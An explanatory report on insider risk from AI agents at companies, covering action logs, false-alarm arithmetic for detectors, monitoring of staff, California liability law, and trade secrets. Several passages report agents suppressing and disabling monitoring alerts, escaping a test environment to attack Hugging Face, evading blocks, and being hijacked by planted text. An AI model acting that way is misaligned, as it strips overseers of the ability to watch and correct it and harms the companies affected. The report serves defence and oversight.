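Many companies struggle to work out afterwards what an agent did. Pogorelec (2026), in *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions*, takes the 40% figure from a report by Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software. The figure is believable because many companies run agents on shared accounts. Jones (2026), in *Security teams increasingly outflanked by AI agents*, covers a warning in another report that non-human identities are outgrowing the systems meant to track them.

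Suppose a log shows only that the purchasing manager's account opened a contract at 2:14 a.m. She may have been working late, a thief may have had her password, her agent may have been doing its job, or the agent may have been following instructions planted in text it read. Investigators need more detail to tell which happened.

| What the log records | What investigators can learn from it |
|---|---|
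| The account, and whether a person or an agent was using it | Whether the manager opened the contract herself |
| The agent's identifier and its owner at the time | Which agent did it, and whom to ask |
| The request or schedule that started the task | Whether anyone wanted this work done |
| What the agent read before it acted, and where the text came from | Whether a stranger's email prompted the action |
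| Each tool call and its result | What data the agent opened, changed or sent |
| The model version and standing instructions | Whether a recent update explains the behaviour |
| Any approval, and who gave it | Whether a person could have stopped it |

The first row can be the hardest to fill in. The contract system records an AI browser's clicks as the manager's own, so the company has to get the missing information from the agent's log and match the two records. Matching them is much easier if every system stores the same task number.

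The log also has to be stored where the agent can't alter it. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. A company can send its logs to a separate system that doesn't accept the agent's credentials.

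A detailed log is itself worth stealing, because it contains passages from every contract the agent has read. The company could delete the text after a few weeks and keep the list of tool calls for longer, but an investigation that started late would have less evidence.

Even a good log can miss the theft itself. *The Invisible Insider*, an article by the law firm Baker Donelson, describes an employee who has an agent gather confidential information and then photographs the screen with a phone. The software that controls access to documents records only that an authorised person displayed something. To prove the theft, investigators would have to match the agent's session log with security-camera footage and evidence that the phone was nearby. But the agent's log would at least contain the employee's questions, which investigators would not have if the employee had simply opened a folder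 of documents.

### One true alert in 1,100

Harmful actions are so rare that even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day and one in a million is harmful, or about one every ten days. Suppose also that the detector catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones.

On an average day, the detector flags about 100 harmless actions (0.1% of almost 100,000) and 0.09 harmful ones (90% of 0.1). Only about one alert in 1,100 is therefore true. In general, if *p* is the share of actions that are harmful, *d* is the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* is the share of harmless actions that it flags, the share of alerts that are true is:

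*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Catching more of the harmful actions hardly improves this share, but reducing false alarms improves it a great deal.

| Version of the detector | False alarms a day | True alerts |
|---|---|---|
| As described above | 100 | 1 in about 1,100 |
| Catches every harmful action | 100 | 1 in about 1,000 |
| Flags only 0.01% of harmless actions | 10 | 1 in about 110 |
| Checks only the 1,000 riskiest actions each day | 1 | 1 in about 12 |

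The last row applies only if all the harmful actions are among those 1,000, which might be the deletions, bulk exports and messages to outsiders. A company can get much of this benefit by deciding which actions could do serious damage, without buying a better detector.

At ten minutes per alert, 100 alerts take almost 17 hours to check, more than two people can do in an eight-hour day. If a layoff leaves one analyst, she can check 48 in that time. If she picks them at random, the company will notice only about 43% of harmful actions, even though the detector flags 90%. Her attention may also fade, as happened with the testers who approved commands for Claude Code.

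Real alerts about AI are also mostly noise, though less so than in this example. AI-related alerts at security operations centres rose by 685% between February and June 2026, according to The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026). Of these, 94.1% were noise and 5.8% were genuine security risks. A genuine risk needn't involve any harm. An employee creates one by connecting an unapproved agent to her email, which is far more common than the theft of a customer database.

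A company could also let the detector block suspicious actions immediately, without waiting for someone to read an alert. Wrongly blocking 100 actions out of 100,000 may be tolerable. But a blocked agent may look for another way to do the same thing, so the company should also check what it does next.

### Seven hours or 67 days

The security chiefs in the Trellix survey said it takes about seven hours to detect an insider incident and about eight more to respond, according to Pogorelec, and 79% said AI makes these incidents slower and more complicated to investigate. The times are the chiefs' own estimates for all insider incidents, not just those involving agents, and they exclude incidents the companies never found. Some of the most capable insiders stay hidden for years, according to the CREST article on Martin's book, and including a few such cases would greatly raise the average.

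Organisations in the Ponemon study took much longer, needing an average of 67 days to contain each incident, down from an earlier average of 86. Containing an incident probably includes more work than the Trellix respondents counted as responding, such as finding every copy of a stolen file, and every organisation in the Ponemon study had suffered a serious event. Infosecurity Magazine partly credits behavioural analysis for the improvement, but a fall between two averages can't show what caused it.

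Even seven hours is too slow to save a database that an agent can delete in nine seconds. Detection is more useful against slow theft. If the Drift attackers had been copying one customer's records at a steady rate over ten days, cutting them off after 15 hours would have limited the loss to about 6% of the ten-day total.

Companies can't always monitor more closely. The most common barrier to detection in the Trellix survey, cited by 46%, was privacy, legal and compliance limits on monitoring. Most of the chiefs also lacked a clear view of how employees use AI, and 68% said their policies don't address AI risks very well. Giving an agent its own identity can ease the conflict between monitoring and privacy, because the company can record the agent's actions without recording everything an employee does. People's requests to the agent still reveal something about them, so the company should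 tell staff what it keeps.

### Watching people who fear for their jobs

A company planning layoffs has a reason to monitor staff more closely, since some of them will soon have a grievance and a working login. But an employee who fears for her job may take the monitoring to mean that her employer expects her to steal, or is looking for an excuse to dismiss her.

The evidence that monitoring causes resentment is indirect. CERT found less insider misbehaviour where employees felt supported, and close monitoring could plausibly make them feel less supported. But the finding is about support, and employees may still feel supported if the company explains its monitoring well. Martin thinks the purpose of personnel security is to build trust as well as reduce risk, and calls trust its "universal currency", but this is an expert's judgment and doesn't show how much monitoring people will accept.

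There is also a good case for monitoring. Detailed records let prosecutors reconstruct the Akhter brothers' hour of sabotage almost minute by minute. Records can protect honest staff too. If an agent leaks a contract through the buyer's account at 2 a.m., a log that separates the buyer's actions from the agent's may save her job.

The effect of monitoring probably depends on what the company watches. Recording every bulk export from the contracts database, whether a person or an agent makes it, singles nobody out. Software that scores people for working late or searches their messages for anger is much more personal. Martin points out that insiders adapt to the defences they know about. A deliberate thief may therefore avoid the software while everyone else puts up with it.

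A large employer could test how monitoring affects morale by introducing it in some offices a few months before others. It could then compare the two groups' resignations and anonymous answers about how supported people feel.

### Responsibility inside the company

If an employee tells an agent to steal, she is responsible for the theft. If planted text hijacks an approved agent that she is using as instructed, blaming her makes little sense. An employee who connects an unapproved agent after a clear warning falls somewhere in between. The log of her requests helps distinguish these cases, which is another reason to keep it.

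An agent's owner can reasonably answer for keeping its instructions and permissions up to date, as long as they know about it and can change it. A manager who inherited eight analysts' agents overnight has had no chance to do this. The company could give new owners a fixed period to review each agent, then suspend any that nobody has accepted by then.

In the Trellix survey, 92% of security chiefs said their accountability for insider incidents had grown over the year, and 69% worried about their own liability. 74% said their board didn't clearly understand the risk, and 52% had no insider-risk strategy in operation. These answers don't show how often anyone sues security chiefs. A chief who asked in writing for the staff needed to retire old agents, and didn't get them, would probably be in a better position than one who never asked.

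### What California law already settles

An outsider who loses money will usually seek compensation from the company, because US employers are generally liable for harm that employees carelessly cause in the course of their work. Nobody can sue the agent, since it isn't a legal person. California has a general rule, described in the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025), that everyone is responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care in managing their property or person. A company that carelessly gives an agent too much access could fall under that rule.

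AB 316 added a more specific rule to California's Civil Code, section 1714.46, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46* (2025). Defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed someone can't defend themselves by claiming that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026). The rule therefore covers both the employer that uses an agent and the supplier that built it.

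The rule removes one defence, but it doesn't make anyone automatically liable. Suppose the manufacturer's agent sends Harlow Castings' prices to a competitor, and Harlow sues in California. The manufacturer can't argue that the agent acted on its own, but it can still argue that it didn't cause the loss, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else, such as the agent's developer, was partly at fault. If Harlow claims negligence, it has to show that the manufacturer was careless, which would be easier if the agent could open every supplier's contracts.

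### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on state unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and of testing models without proper oversight when it knew they were dangerous.

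Much of the case is about monitoring. According to the complaint, the attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI had ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents were escaping the test environment. As the complaint presents OpenAI's account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it withheld details from investigators. Johnson (2026) also reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that evaluators such as METR have told Congress that many leading AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test.

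Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit seems to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since the attack, and to its stronger safeguards. The state's claims are still allegations. A public interest law nonprofit had already filed its own suit over the attack in September, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

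A win for California wouldn't decide who pays when an ordinary company's agent leaks a customer list, because this case concerns a developer's tests and an attack on another company. It could still affect employers by changing what counts as foreseeable. Law360's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents A 'Warning Shot' For Cos. Everywhere* predicts that people will start to see cyber incidents carried out by agents as foreseeable, and so expect companies that use agents to have reasonable protection. That seems likely, since each publicised incident makes it harder to claim that nobody could have known, but a court could still find a particular attack unforeseeable.

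The allegation about missed signs should also worry a company that gets 100 alerts a day. After an incident, the other side's lawyers can pick out the one true alert and ask why nobody acted on it. The company will have a better answer if it wrote down beforehand which alerts it checks first and why.

### Keeping a trade secret secret

A trade secret is information, such as a recipe or price formula, that is valuable because competitors don't have it. A company loses legal protection if it doesn't take reasonable measures to keep the information secret, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics*. This matters during staff turnover, when people who know the secrets leave for competitors and their old employer may want to sue.

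Sachdev's (2025) *"Reasonable [Cybersecurity] Measures" for Digital Trade Secrets* explains that in the United States, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act requires "reasonable measures" to protect trade secrets, and the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model law for states, requires similar steps. That requirement is settled, but what counts as reasonable for digital secrets is much less clear. Courts weigh all of a company's precautions together and don't demand perfection, according to Brooks Kushman's *Protecting Your Best Kept Secrets*. But a company with no meaningful precautions can lose its claim, however valuable the secret.

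Several lawyers now argue that these precautions must include limits on agents. In *AI Everywhere, Secrets at Risk*, Proskauer says that reasonable measures must now account for AI-enabled work. Nealon, in *Protecting Trade Secrets When AI Agents Go Rogue*, considers the courts' guidance on liability uncertain and advises companies to examine agents' permissions and technical limits. A commentator quoted by Bloomberg Government recalls fears in the 1990s that the internet would destroy trade secrets. The internet raised the standard of protection instead, and the commentator expects AI to do the same.

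The lawyers go further than settled law when they say a company must restrict its agents or lose protection. Courts weigh precautions together, so one agent with too much access wouldn't automatically defeat a company's claim. Law firms also sell advice on these precautions. But their reasoning is sound. If the manufacturer keeps an alloy recipe in a locked folder and then connects the folder to an agent that any employee can question, the lock protects very little. A former employee accused of stealing the recipe would have good reason to point this out in court.

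The manufacturer can deal with this before a layoff by listing its few most valuable secrets, finding out which agents can read them, and removing access unless someone can explain why the agent needs it. A dated record of the review would give the company something to show a judge if a former employee later took the recipe to a competitor.
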